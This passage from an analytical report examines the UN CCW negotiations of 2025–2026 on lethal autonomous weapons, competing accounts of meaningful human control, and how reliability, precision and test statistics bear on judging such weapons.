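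The ICRC, which attends as an observer, wanted states to start negotiating a binding protocol. It welcomed the report's statement that control and human judgement must remain in the use of force. But it called the report a "missed opportunity" because the text mostly restated general legal principles instead of giving developers and users the operational guidance they needed. It repeated its call for bans on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people.

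Russia and the United States both accept that people have a necessary role in the use of autonomous weapons, and both want to decide for themselves what that role is, though the American directive does make officials check a weapon against a written list. Türkiye put the same reservation most bluntly on the last day of the experts' meeting. According to the United Nations transcript, it said that references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and should not be read as requiring constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use.

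### The draft of December 2025

The experts' group had worked since 2024 under Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador. Its task was to agree on "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be a treaty or something weaker. It met for thirty days over three years, working from a "rolling text", a draft that the chair revised as delegations objected.

The version of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), said that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" was needed to keep the use and effects of these weapons within the law. "Context-appropriate" is about as elastic as the American "appropriate". The draft went further than the directive in one respect, however, because it listed measures by which states should ensure such control:

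- A human should assess the legal obligations, within a responsible chain of command.
- The people responsible should be able to anticipate and control the weapon's effects, which could mean limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
- The system should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, for instance by learning during the mission.
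- The weapon should allow timely deactivation, or else destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.
- States should confine it to a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.

These measures don't require a person in the loop, and they stop just short of requiring one on the loop. The fourth allows self-deactivation as an alternative to a stop command, so a munition that flew beyond radio range and shut itself down after twenty minutes could satisfy it, even though nobody could have intervened in that time. The list mainly protects the commander's decision beforehand. Fixing the targets, area, time and number of strikes gives the commander something definite to judge, and the clause on mission parameters stops the machine from changing those limits afterwards. In the Dutch advisory council's terms, these are mostly controls on the wider loop.

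Other parts of the draft bear on reliability. One prohibited the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects could not be anticipated and limited as IHL requires. Another said that states should test and evaluate these weapons, including with realistic simulations of their use, so that commanders and operators would understand what the weapons can and cannot do. Under the draft, states should also prevent or reduce automation bias as far as possible. This is unusual in a text of this kind because it treats the operator's trust in the machine as a hazard in itself.

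But the December draft did not require a weapon to be reliable. Its testing clause required an understanding of the weapon but no particular test result. An army could find in careful trials that its drone mistakes buses for military trucks one time in five, teach every operator that figure, and fully comply with the clause. Other clauses would have to prevent the drone's use near a road, mainly the one on effects that nobody can anticipate and limit.

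### A reliability paragraph appears

By the summer the draft had such a requirement. Ireland later recalled that the chair's text of 5 June 2026 had recognised the need for predictability, reliability and traceability. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a draft final report circulated on 7 July, which delegations took into their last session from 31 August to 4 September. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) says that paragraph 39(c) of that draft required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, and that the functions for identifying, selecting and engaging targets had to be "adequately predictable and reliable". Testing now had to include realistic and variable operating environments.

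The four words describe different requirements. A weapon is reliable if it performs its task correctly often enough under stated conditions, and predictable if people can foresee what it will do. A loitering munition might recognise radars almost without error and still be unpredictable to the commander who launches it over a region where the enemy keeps moving them. Traceability means that investigators can later reconstruct how the system came to attack something. Explainability means that people can understand why it treated an object as a target. Only reliability is easy to measure as a rate, and even for that the draft used the word "adequately" without specifying a rate.

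The ICRC considered these requirements essential to making human control meaningful. A commander who approves a three-hour patrol over a valley is judging effects that haven't happened yet, and can judge them only if the weapon behaves roughly as expected. In the United Nations transcript of the talks, Mexico similarly welcomed predictability, explainability and traceability as foundations for meaningful human control and accountability.

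The July draft also no longer restricted autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. The ICRC wanted that restriction restored, and gave the example of a civilian bus that soldiers use temporarily and then return to civilian service. A weapon allowed to target the bus because of this temporary use may strike after the soldiers have left. A highly reliable sensor would not prevent this, because it would still be identifying the right bus.

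Human Rights Watch (2026) focused on the control clauses. It asked delegations to keep the assurance that only a human can change a system's targets and mission parameters, and to keep the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon. It also wanted "human" attached to both "judgment" and "control". Delegations were moving towards "control and human judgment", in which "human" describes only "judgment". According to the United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the earlier wording but could accept the new one because the text made clear elsewhere that humans exercise the control.

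### The last two days

On the morning of Thursday 3 September, with a day and a half left, the chair, in den Bosch, circulated another revision. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the transcript of that session, records the chair's explanation of the changes. The chair had removed an entire paragraph, which Austria described as dealing with manufacturing among other matters. Under a similar clause in December, states were not to make, acquire or transfer weapons that could not comply with IHL. Some delegations would not accept "shall" in the paragraph because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already have, so the chair left the matter for future negotiations.

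The draft still contained the reliability paragraph. The chair, in den Bosch, acknowledged that some delegations did not regard its terms as agreed concepts in IHL or as having a shared meaning. But a large number considered the paragraph very important, so he had kept the terms and tried to clarify them. Switzerland warned that any further deletion or dilution could endanger the whole package, and Brazil said much the same. The United States considered the draft a sufficiently robust basis for further work, but said it still had to distinguish correctly between statements of existing law and other statements.

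The group adopted its report on the evening of Friday 4 September without the reliability paragraph, 39(c), which was removed in the final hours. Brazil, Norway, Ireland and Cuba all said at the preparatory meeting the following week that it had been dropped, according to the United Nations transcript. Brazil also said, incorrectly, that the wording had been in every earlier version of the rolling text. The December draft doesn't have it, and the paragraph was added between then and the summer.

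Norway and France said that the report also left out the requirement for a human to authorise material changes to mission and target parameters. Türkiye was still referring to a provision on mission parameters on Friday, a few hours before the report was adopted, so this requirement also seems to have been cut very late. The table compares the versions, and its last column is based on what delegations and the ICRC said about the report.

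| Clause | December 2025 draft | Drafts of June to 3 September 2026 | Report of 4 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Human judgement and control, reworded in the final week | "Control and human judgment" |
| Ban on use if nobody can anticipate and limit the effects | Yes | Yes | No, according to Brazil and the ICRC |
| Reliability and predictability | No | Yes | No |
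| Human authority over changes to mission parameters | Yes | Yes | No |
| Restriction to military objects | Yes | Absent by July | No delegation reported its return |
| Legal review after modification | Yes | Yes | No, according to Ireland and France |
| Testing | Yes, with realistic simulations | Yes, in realistic and variable environments | Technical details still open, according to France |
| Means of deactivation | Yes, or self-deactivation | Yes | Unclear |
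| Measures against bias | Yes, including automation bias | Unclear | Yes, but unclear for automation bias |

Austria complained that "a few delegations" had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute, but did not name them. The objection that the chair reported on Thursday is still worth considering. IHL prohibits indiscriminate attacks but has no explicit rule on "reliability", so a state might reasonably worry that others would come to see the new term as a legal duty it had never accepted. "Adequately reliable" is also vague. One army could use it to mean one false alarm in a hundred engagements, and another to mean one in a million.

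The ICRC replied that the paragraph put an existing rule into practical terms. Someone who can't anticipate what a weapon will hit can't direct it at a military objective, and the law already forbids attacks that aren't directed at one. This argument is persuasive with regard to the commander's knowledge. The paragraph's vagueness was a reason to define its terms, which the chair had tried to do, but the group ran out of time. The paragraph would also have required little of the United States beyond its own directive, which already requires officials to assess an autonomous weapon's reliability under realistic conditions before fielding it.

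None of these texts sets a numerical reliability threshold. The directive refers to a sufficient standard and acceptable levels. The December draft calls for tests but doesn't specify a required outcome. The summer drafts called for adequacy, but the September report dropped the word.

### What the September report still contains

The report says that control and human judgement are needed to comply with the law. In the United Nations transcript, the United States said that the paragraphs explaining these concepts reflected "critical advances in our collective thinking". The report also lists some basic measures for keeping that control and says that states cannot transfer accountability to machines. Italy explained that people may exercise judgement and control "directly or indirectly". Indirect control presumably includes setting a weapon's limits in advance, so this text would still allow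 human-out-of-the-loop weapons as long as someone has chosen those limits well.

Its other achievement is a definition. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on an international law blog, quotes paragraph 25, which describes a combination of weapons and other components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without intervention by a human operating the system. In den Bosch put on record that "capable" applies to everything after it, and that neither a system's purpose nor its primary function matters. A Patriot battery whose crew approve every shot would therefore fall within the definition, because it can engage targets by itself when they change the mode. The American directive also counts a weapon with both modes as autonomous, although it exempts many defensive ones from senior review.

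The two texts also make nearly the same distinction between a specific group of targets and a class of targets. In den Bosch explained that a "specific group of targets" means a grouping that the people planning the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation. If they choose only a class and the system decides which members to attack, the system remains within the definition. The Pentagon distinguishes a specific target group from a model of tank. Under either text, the legal classification of a swarm sent to attack one formation changes if it begins to look for tanks in general.

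The blog post also points out that "operating together" is looser than "functionally integrated", the phrase used in earlier drafts. The chair thought the two phrases meant the same thing. The post questions this, using the example of a network in which one sensor spots a possible target, an analytical program processes the data and a weapon somewhere else uses the result. Read literally, the definition could cover the sensor and the program as components of an autonomous weapon. Lawyers might then have to review software that no one bought as a weapon. The definition could also cover some of the target-recommendation software that the ICRC's definition leaves out, at least where the software sends its output to a weapon that fires without approval.

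### Two more years

The report left the next step to the convention's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. In September, Brazil had spoken for 47 states that wanted to negotiate an instrument, and Algeria had done the same for the African members. By the middle of the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a legally binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

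Singapore had said beforehand that it shared the hope for binding rules, but thought a treaty would hardly be effective without the states most able to build and use these weapons. Austria, Ireland and others replied that another round of discussion would settle nothing, because the remaining disputes were about what to permit, and only negotiation could resolve those. Both points have merit, since the states whose signatures would matter most were among the least willing to negotiate a treaty, and more than ten years of talks had not changed that.

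The conference did not agree to negotiate a treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, prevented an agreement under the consensus rule. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and said existing law was sufficient. On 21 November, the members instead gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to draw up an international instrument. They will decide whether it will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework after the drafting is finished.

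Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate diluted. The group's new task is more definite, since it now has to write an instrument rather than elements of one. But the consensus rule will still apply when it finishes, so any state that opposed a treaty in November can do so again in 2028.

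The deleted clauses may well return before then. France wants experts to revisit the tests, legal reviews of modified weapons, and limits on a system's ability to change its own mission. The United States has also said that the review of modified systems is a subject that needs more time. Norway said in September that negotiators could take up the outstanding issues while drafting the instrument, and it listed reliability and predictability among the things missing from the report. Until the group reaches an agreement, states remain bound by IHL and any rules they have set for themselves.

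## What makes human judgement over an attack meaningful

A rule that people must exercise judgement has little force until someone specifies what they must know and be able to do. American policy and the UN drafts left much of this unspecified. Most attempts to specify it use the phrase "meaningful human control", which the British campaign group Article 36 coined in 2013.

### Information, action and accountability

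Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) was a reply to the British government, after a minister told Parliament that weapons would "always be under human control". But a 2011 Ministry of Defence note had described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports to a supervisor, and had called it "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire on its own. The ministry thought this would be legal if the system assessed the legal principles properly. Article 36 answered that a promise of human control with no further detail would cover even an aircraft that fired on its own, because somebody always sets some limits on a weapon's mission.

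Article 36 called for three things. The operator and the planners need information about the target area, the weapon's effects there, the aims of the mission, and the reason for treating a particular object as a target. A person has to start the attack by a positive action. The people who assessed the information and carried out the attack must also answer for the result. Article 36 applied these requirements to each individual attack. One attack may include several objects, but in its view control stops being meaningful when a weapon carries out a series of attacks that each need timely consideration.

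In a later paper for the UN talks, Article 36 (2016) worried that autonomy would broaden the meaning of "attack". If a commander could treat a month of strikes across a province as a single attack, one legal judgement would cover all of them, including some that would be unlawful taken alone. Article 36 also added a requirement that the technology be predictable, reliable and transparent to its users. "Reliable" here includes failing safely. For example, a drone that loses track of its position fails more safely by coming down unarmed in a field than by picking another target.

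### A standard that existing weapons can meet

In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) started from the weapons that armed forces already use. They objected to a stricter proposal from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scholars, under which a commander must have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and a way to call off the attack quickly. People who fired catapults had neither, and Horowitz and Scharre argued that a definition that rules out most of the weapons in history can't explain what is new about autonomy.

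At the opposite extreme, they imagined a person in a room who fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light comes on. This person fires every shot without knowing at what or why. Their own standard is meant to exclude this case without excluding ordinary soldiers. It requires operators to make informed, conscious decisions, with enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to judge whether the attack is lawful, and it requires a properly designed and tested weapon and trained operators.

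A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range can meet this standard by weighing the sensor data against what they know about the weapon and the situation. No one person needs all the information. A pilot who bombs a planned target may rely on the lawyers and staff who chose it, and each of them is responsible for their own part.

Horowitz and Scharre think that crews with supervised missile defences also exercise meaningful control, through the rules they set, the decision to switch the system on, and their ability to switch it off. That is plausible for a crew who know their surroundings well. But in their primer they only assert that nobody in their examples is pressing a button because a light came on, and the former C-RAM operator whom DiNapoli cited described a job close to that. A standard drawn from current practice will be realistic, but it may also count that practice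 as meaningful control whatever it involves.

### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) takes a test of control from the philosophy of moral responsibility and applies it to people and machines acting together. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had argued that people are responsible for an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. An agoraphobic who sees a stranger in trouble but cannot step outside to help lacks this kind of control, since even a strong reason doesn't change what they do.

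Their first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Suppose a commander would hold fire if children were at the target. The system must detect any children who are there, must not report children who aren't, and must change its behaviour accordingly. The condition therefore covers both what the system did and what it would have done if the facts had been different.

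A system can score well in tests and still fail at tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies, but only because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background and the husky photographs did not. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. A drone trained on pictures of military trucks on dirt tracks might do well in trials and then attack a farmer's lorry on a similar track. Since no sensor is perfect, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that somebody may have to set a threshold for how reliably a system must respond. Reliability evidence can help to show that a weapon meets the tracking condition, provided that testers vary the background as well as the target.

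The second condition, tracing, concerns the people who design or use the weapon. A drunk driver may be incapable of steering at the moment of a crash, but we trace responsibility back to the earlier choice to drink. With a weapon, at least one of the people involved must understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. The condition can fail without bad intent if nobody has both the understanding and the sense of responsibility. For example, programmers may know that their software confuses certain vehicles but assume that commanders will deal with it, while the commanders accept responsibility for using the weapon but overrate the software.

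On this account, a weapon can be under meaningful control even when someone uses it to do wrong. For example, a commander who knowingly uses a crude weapon for an unlawful attack has it under control, because it serves the commander's purpose and the blame is easy to trace.

The account also addresses a dispute over when a person must decide. The philosopher Peter Asaro holds that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens, while Mark Roorda has argued that NATO's targeting procedures are enough if commanders follow them properly beforehand. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control can work at a distance in time and space, but they doubt that existing procedures secure it, because ordering commanders to know what control requires doesn't ensure that they will. A commander would have to know, among other things, how the weapon will perform in that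 particular place, whether the enemy can tamper with its software, and whether the staff can shut it down at once.

### Limits on where and when the weapon works

A force can leave the commander less to foresee by limiting how a weapon is used. The ICRC (2022) proposes limits on the types of target, on the duration, area and scale of use, and on the situation, for instance by using weapons only where there are no civilians. It also calls for effective supervision that allows people to intervene and deactivate the weapon in time.

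Limits on area and time help because a commander's knowledge goes out of date as people and vehicles come and go, and the commander's own aims may change. Article 36 argues that a larger area or a longer mission always means less control when the surroundings are equally complex. Complexity matters because a commander may understand a large stretch of sea better than a few streets. Forces can also simplify the surroundings, and the ICRC says some already put up barriers to keep civilians out of areas where an autonomous weapon is active.

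The reason for limiting target types is similar. A warship is unlikely to stop being a military objective during an hour's patrol, but a soldier can be wounded or surrender in seconds. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law, which is one reason it wants that use banned.

### Instructions given beforehand

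Under "meaningful human command", a commander exercises judgement through instructions given before the weapon acts. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) develops the idea for systems that act too fast for anyone to follow, or so slowly that the people watching lose concentration. Devitt argues that training can speed up a soldier's reactions but not careful deliberation, so deliberation has to happen in advance.

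Her model is the advance care directive, in which patients record the treatments they would accept if they could no longer decide. In an "advance control directive", a commander would decide what a system may and may not do. The commander would first rehearse with the system in simulation, slowed down or sped up to a human pace, and consult experts about what might go wrong. The quality of this process matters as much as the commander's signature on the directive. A commander who was given only selected facts, like a patient who was misled, could not be fully responsible for the result.

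Devitt admits there is plenty of evidence that medical care directives fail to affect the outcomes that matter, since illnesses change rapidly and conversations rarely cover what actually happens. She answers that people can restrict a machine to the few functions they have managed to plan for, and that the machine won't change its mind. This seems right, but it makes the proposal depend on limits much like the ICRC's. A directive for one hour over an empty valley could be thorough, but it is hard to see how anyone could write a thorough one for a week over a city.

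Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, base their version on mission command, in which commanders tell subordinates what to achieve and let them work out how. They think "control" implies micromanagement, and that it slows the machine down and depends on radio links that an enemy will attack.

Hepworth and colleagues give the example of an unmanned vehicle carrying a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to report back if a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time. A fallen tree then forces a detour of 7 per cent, the vehicle's message doesn't get through, and it takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the detour partway through. Hepworth and colleagues present this as initiative within the commander's intent, which is hard to fault for an ambulance. A munition doing the equivalent would search beyond its permitted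 area because nobody had answered. The UN drafts before September would have required human intervention for a significant change of that kind. If commanders exercise their judgement by setting limits, a weapon that can relax those limits is no longer constrained by that judgement.

Hepworth and colleagues also concede that the mutual trust between people that mission command relies on does not extend to machines. A commander can have only confidence in a machine, and the evidence for that confidence has to come largely from the machine's performance.

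### Five conditions, and what reliability evidence adds

These accounts disagree about when a person must act, but they have much in common. Drawing on two earlier reviews, Hepworth and colleagues list four elements that recur in definitions of meaningful human control: training and information, the means and time to intervene, tested reliability, and accountability. The table reorganises these elements and the ICRC's concern for surroundings into five conditions that a person has to meet.

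| Condition | What reliability evidence can help with | What it cannot supply |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the target and its surroundings | How often the system identifies such targets correctly in tested conditions | Who is near this target now, and whether the harm would be excessive |
| Understanding of what the weapon will do | Its usual behaviour, its error rates and its known ways of failing | Its behaviour in conditions that nobody tested |
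| Time to consider the attack | Which kinds of case are doubtful and deserve the most attention | More seconds |
| Power to change the outcome | Whether the stop command and automatic shutdown work | Permission to refuse, or the confidence to do so |
| Responsibility | What the commander could have known about the risk of error | A person who accepts the duty and answers for it |

Evidence helps most with understanding the weapon. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, argues that operators must know that a system is reliable and suits the setting. She compares an expert archer, who senses the wind and waits for a lull, with a novice who shoots rashly. The novice may want to hit the bullseye just as much but lacks the skill to do it. An operator who doesn't know how a drone behaves in fog is more like the novice.

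Devitt also distinguishes being right from having good grounds. A soldier might decide that someone is a civilian because Médecins Sans Frontières is treating them. The soldier may be right, but partly by luck, because the organisation treats fighters too. Good test results can give an operator better grounds for trusting an identification, but they don't help with the separate judgement of proportionality.

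### Three operators

Three invented operators show how the conditions work in practice.

If a human-in-the-loop system displays a map position and the words "military vehicle" every six seconds, and the operator presses "approve" each time, the operator will approve 100 attacks in ten minutes. If the software is wrong 5 per cent of the time, about five of those attacks will be directed at something else. Nothing on the screen indicates which five, and knowing the error rate doesn't help to find them, so although the operator can refuse any strike, they never have a reason to refuse a particular one.

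Suppose a naval operator supervises a human-on-the-loop system on a ship far from any air or shipping route. The system fires at small, fast objects heading for the ship. The operator has confirmed that no friendly aircraft are in the area, has switched on the automatic mode and is watching the radar. If six missiles arrive together, the operator has no time to consider each one. The operator made the important judgement earlier, on concluding that anything matching that description there that night would be a missile. The operator must still notice if this stops being true, perhaps because the ship's helicopter is returning, and turn the system off in time. Tests can show how well the system tells a helicopter from a missile.

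A drone operator launches a human-out-of-the-loop munition that nobody can recall. It attacks only one model of air-defence radar, within four square kilometres of desert, between two and three in the morning, and then shuts itself down. Surveillance that evening found one such radar and no houses, tents or roads. The operator has spent an hour planning the attack with a lawyer and knows how the munition performed in desert trials. One condition is only partly met, because nobody can call off the strike if a family camps beside the radar at a quarter past two. The ICRC, which asks for supervision and timely intervention, would count that heavily against the weapon. Still, this operator has considered a particular target and its surroundings, which the targeting operator did not do for any of 100 approvals.

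The naval and drone operators exercise more judgement than the targeting operator, who has the most control according to the labels. Small changes in circumstances would also reverse these assessments while the labels stayed the same. If the targeting operator had two minutes of live video for each vehicle, and superiors who accepted refusals, the approvals could be real decisions. If the ship sailed into a strait beneath an airliner route, the naval operator's earlier conclusion would no longer hold. If the drone's patrol grew to a whole day and included a motorway, the operator would have approved little more than which model of radar to attack.

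### The objection that the concept is too vague

These verdicts rely on words such as "enough" and "narrow", which worries people who would have to write or follow a rule. Horowitz and Scharre warned that, without a clear definition, meaningful human control could become a "pleasant-sounding catchphrase" and lead to flawed policy. They left open whether such control should apply to the rules of engagement, to the order for a particular attack, or to the weapon's design. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, note that even supporters of the concept have not settled what it requires. The philosophical paper *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* describes the concept as still relatively vague and contested in law.

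Article 36's *Evaluating human control* calls the term "meaningful human control" a "placeholder". The group argued in a 2016 paper that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would be just as vague until states agreed on the details. That is a fair defence of the word "meaningful", but it doesn't tell an operator what to do.

A stronger reply is that people can work out the details for each weapon. Cook's *Taming Killer Robots*, a paper from the US Air Force's Air University, proposes judging each system on time, geography and discernment. IHL already uses open standards like this, and commanders must apply its ban on "excessive" harm without a numerical threshold. The concept is also clear enough to show that the targeting operator's routine is unacceptable, even though it would satisfy a rule that only required a human in the loop.

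It gives much less help with cases in the middle, such as the tank formation that scatters before the drones arrive. Article 36 describes a similar group of vehicles, and accepts that neither the law nor its own list of elements settles how far they can spread out before one decision no longer covers them all. A force could fix a maximum area and duration for each weapon and type of terrain. Trials would help it choose these limits by showing how errors increase as the surroundings become more cluttered. It would still have to decide how much risk to civilians to accept, which trials cannot measure.

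## What reliability data can and cannot show

Trials can help a force limit where and for how long a weapon operates only if people know what the trials measured. A manufacturer might call a drone "98 per cent accurate" because it labelled 98 per cent of a set of photographs correctly, or because it hit the target on 98 flights out of 100. Neither figure measures how often the drone would attack a civilian vehicle such as a bus.

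### Five measures of performance

A weapon's reliability is a probability that holds only for stated conditions and a stated period. For example, testers might fly a hypothetical drone that searches for tanks with a camera on 100 two-hour patrols over dry farmland in daylight, with one tank in the area each time. If the drone attacks the tank and nothing else on 95 patrols, its estimated reliability is 95 per cent for patrols of that kind.

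The stated period can matter a great deal. In 1991 a Patriot battery failed to stop a Scud missile that hit a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. According to *Machine Failing*, a study of software in military accidents, the battery's computer tracked missiles less precisely after running for a long time without a restart. Specialists had written a fix but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to leave the computer on for so long.

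Accuracy is narrower than reliability. In the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, accuracy is the percentage of correct classifications over a specific dataset. A drone could label 98 per cent of photographs correctly and still fail on half its patrols because its motor overheats. An American radar-jamming pod, the NGJ-MB, had a similar problem. The Pentagon's independent test office, DOT&E, found that it worked at least as well as the older pod against the threats in the trials but judged it unsuitable for missions, mainly because of reliability problems, FlightGlobal reports.

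Robustness is how well performance holds up when conditions change. If a drone finds 98 per cent of clean tanks but only 60 per cent of muddy ones, it is accurate on clean tanks but not very robust.

Predictability is how well people can foresee what a system will do. Two drones might each find 90 per cent of tanks, one because it misses them whenever it rains and the other because it misses one in ten for no apparent reason. The second is harder to use responsibly because a commander can keep the first on the ground in wet weather but cannot foresee when the second will fail.

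Many classifiers also attach a confidence score to each identification. These scores are well calibrated if about 90 of every 100 objects marked "90 per cent tank" are tanks. If only 60 are, an operator who trusts the scores will approve 40 wrong attacks in every 100. Good calibration doesn't by itself make a classifier useful. In a test where half the objects are tanks, software that marked every object "50 per cent tank" would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help an operator tell tanks from other objects.

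### When almost everything in the sky is friendly

A weapon that identifies targets can miss a real target or raise a false alarm. Engineers can usually make one error rarer and the other more common by changing how much evidence the system needs before it raises an alarm. A single accuracy figure combines both errors, which is seriously misleading when real targets are rare.

Ballistic missiles were very rare over Iraq in 2003. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, counted nine ballistic missile engagements by Patriot batteries in 30 days, during which coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties (a sortie is one flight by one aircraft). The table shows what an apparently excellent warning system would produce on average over the month. In this invented example, the system detects 99 per cent of missiles and mistakes only 0.1 per cent of friendly sorties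 for missiles.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy missiles | 8.9 | 0.1 | 9 |
| Friendly sorties | 41 | 40,959 | 41,000 |

There would be about 50 alarms, of which about nine would be real. The share of alarms that are correct is called precision:

precision = (0.99 × 9) / (0.99 × 9 + 0.001 × 41,000) ≈ 0.18.

So only 18 per cent of the alarms would be correct, and a crew that fired at every alarm would fire at 41 friendly aircraft. Yet the system's accuracy would be 99.9 per cent, because it raises no alarm for nearly 41,000 friendly flights. An alarm that never sounded would miss every missile and still have a higher accuracy, at 99.98 per cent.

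Raising detection from 99 per cent to 100 would leave precision at 18 per cent, while cutting the false-alarm rate tenfold, to 0.01 per cent, would raise it to about 68 per cent. The mix of traffic matters just as much. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles that month instead of nine, the original system's precision would have been 96 per cent.

This is why a precision figure from a laboratory doesn't carry over to a battlefield. If a test set contained equal numbers of missiles and aircraft, the same system would have a precision of 99.9 per cent. The detection and false-alarm rates may carry over if the test conditions were realistic, but someone has to recalculate precision for the traffic the crew expects.

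The calculation treats each sortie as one chance of error, though a single sortie could present many. The coalition deployed about 60 Patriot units, and the Defense Science Board estimated that they could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. It warned that with so many chances, even very unlikely failures could lead to fratricide.

### How many trials a claim needs

Rare errors are also hard to find by testing. If a weapon fails with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians ask how large *p* could be before a clean run became implausible, and usually draw the line at a chance of one in twenty. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives, when *n* is large,

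*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 300 trials without a failure, testers can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent, a calculation sometimes called the rule of three. To claim a rate below 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence, they need about 30,000 trials without a failure, which would take more than four years at 20 a day. If one trial fails, they need about 47,000 in total.

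The rule gives an upper limit on the failure rate, so a weapon with 300 clean trials may be much better than 99 per cent reliable, but those trials alone cannot show whether it is.

Patriot batteries shot down two coalition aircraft in the 2003 campaign, or about one for every 20,000 sorties. If that was the underlying rate, a trial of 1,000 flights past a battery would have had a 95 per cent chance of ending without a shootdown, so it probably would not have revealed the danger.

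Testers can learn faster by examining a system's parts, because a part may fail often even when accidents are rare. The equipment that Patriot crews relied on to recognise friendly aircraft had performed poorly in many training exercises before the war, according to the Defense Science Board, which was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Engineers also know a good deal about rocket motors and fuses before testing them, but less about machine-learning components. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) notes that such components may have no underlying physical model that consistently predicts their output, so testers have to test the whole system.

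Trials are easy to overcount. A camera recording 30 frames a second produces 30,000 pictures in under 17 minutes, but if they all show the same truck on the same road, they are closer to one trial than to 30,000.

### Why combat is different from the trials

The rule of three assumes that each use of the weapon is like a random draw from the test conditions. In war, that assumption fails in several ways.

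Testers can sample only a tiny fraction of the conditions an autonomous weapon may face. The Department of Defense guidebook estimates that weather, terrain, passing civilians, friendly forces and enemy actions can combine in billions to trillions of ways. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* quotes the researcher Arthur Holland Michel, who argues that real battlefield data will always vary more than the limited samples engineers use to build and verify these systems.

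An enemy, unlike the weather, tries to defeat a weapon. If a pattern of netting fools a drone's classifier but appears in only one of 10,000 trials, it adds very little to the measured error rate, but an enemy who discovers the pattern can put it on every vehicle. A machine's good record can also help an enemy deceive the people who rely on it. In Devitt's example, a tank crew is aiming at a building with the help of a surveillance feed when an adversary secretly takes over the feed and makes it report civilians in front of the building. The crew has reason to believe the false report because the feed has usually been reliable.

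Software updates can make old evidence obsolete. Strictly speaking, 30,000 clean trials of one version are evidence only about that version. Engineers can reuse the results if they can show that an update doesn't affect the relevant functions, which is plausible for a new map display but much less so for a retrained classifier. Training can produce different models from the same data, and the Department of Defense manual tells testers to allow for this and to consider the effects of compressing a model to fit a platform's computer.

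Some future systems may keep learning after deployment. The Department of Defense guidebook warns that test results for these systems are only a "snapshot". In its example, a vehicle gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces. The change may be barely noticeable until the vehicle has to cross brown ground.

Finally, weapons with the same software share its flaws. If 100 drones each make one attack a day with an average error rate of 1 per cent, and their errors are independent, about one attack a day will be wrong. But if the errors all come from a flaw that appears only in a certain kind of haze, there may be none for 99 days and then 100 on the hundredth. The average is the same in both cases. In the first, the commander can investigate the early errors and stop the attacks, but in the second there are no errors to investigate until 100 happen in one day. Soldiers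 can share mistakes too, through bad training or bad intelligence, but they don't all perceive a scene in the same way.

### How armed forces test these weapons

Testing usually begins with data. The American manual divides it into sets for training, adjusting and checking a model, all of which developers may see. It keeps a fourth set hidden from them so that they can't tailor the model to the test. This independent set must represent realistic operations and include examples unlike the training data. The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. It excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) until test procedures for them mature.

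Testers rely heavily on simulation because live testing of every combat scenario is "simply not feasible", according to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). A simulator can run 30,000 engagements overnight, but none of them will show that mud confuses the drone if the programmers left out mud. DOT&E therefore wants testers to keep comparing simulated predictions with physical tests.

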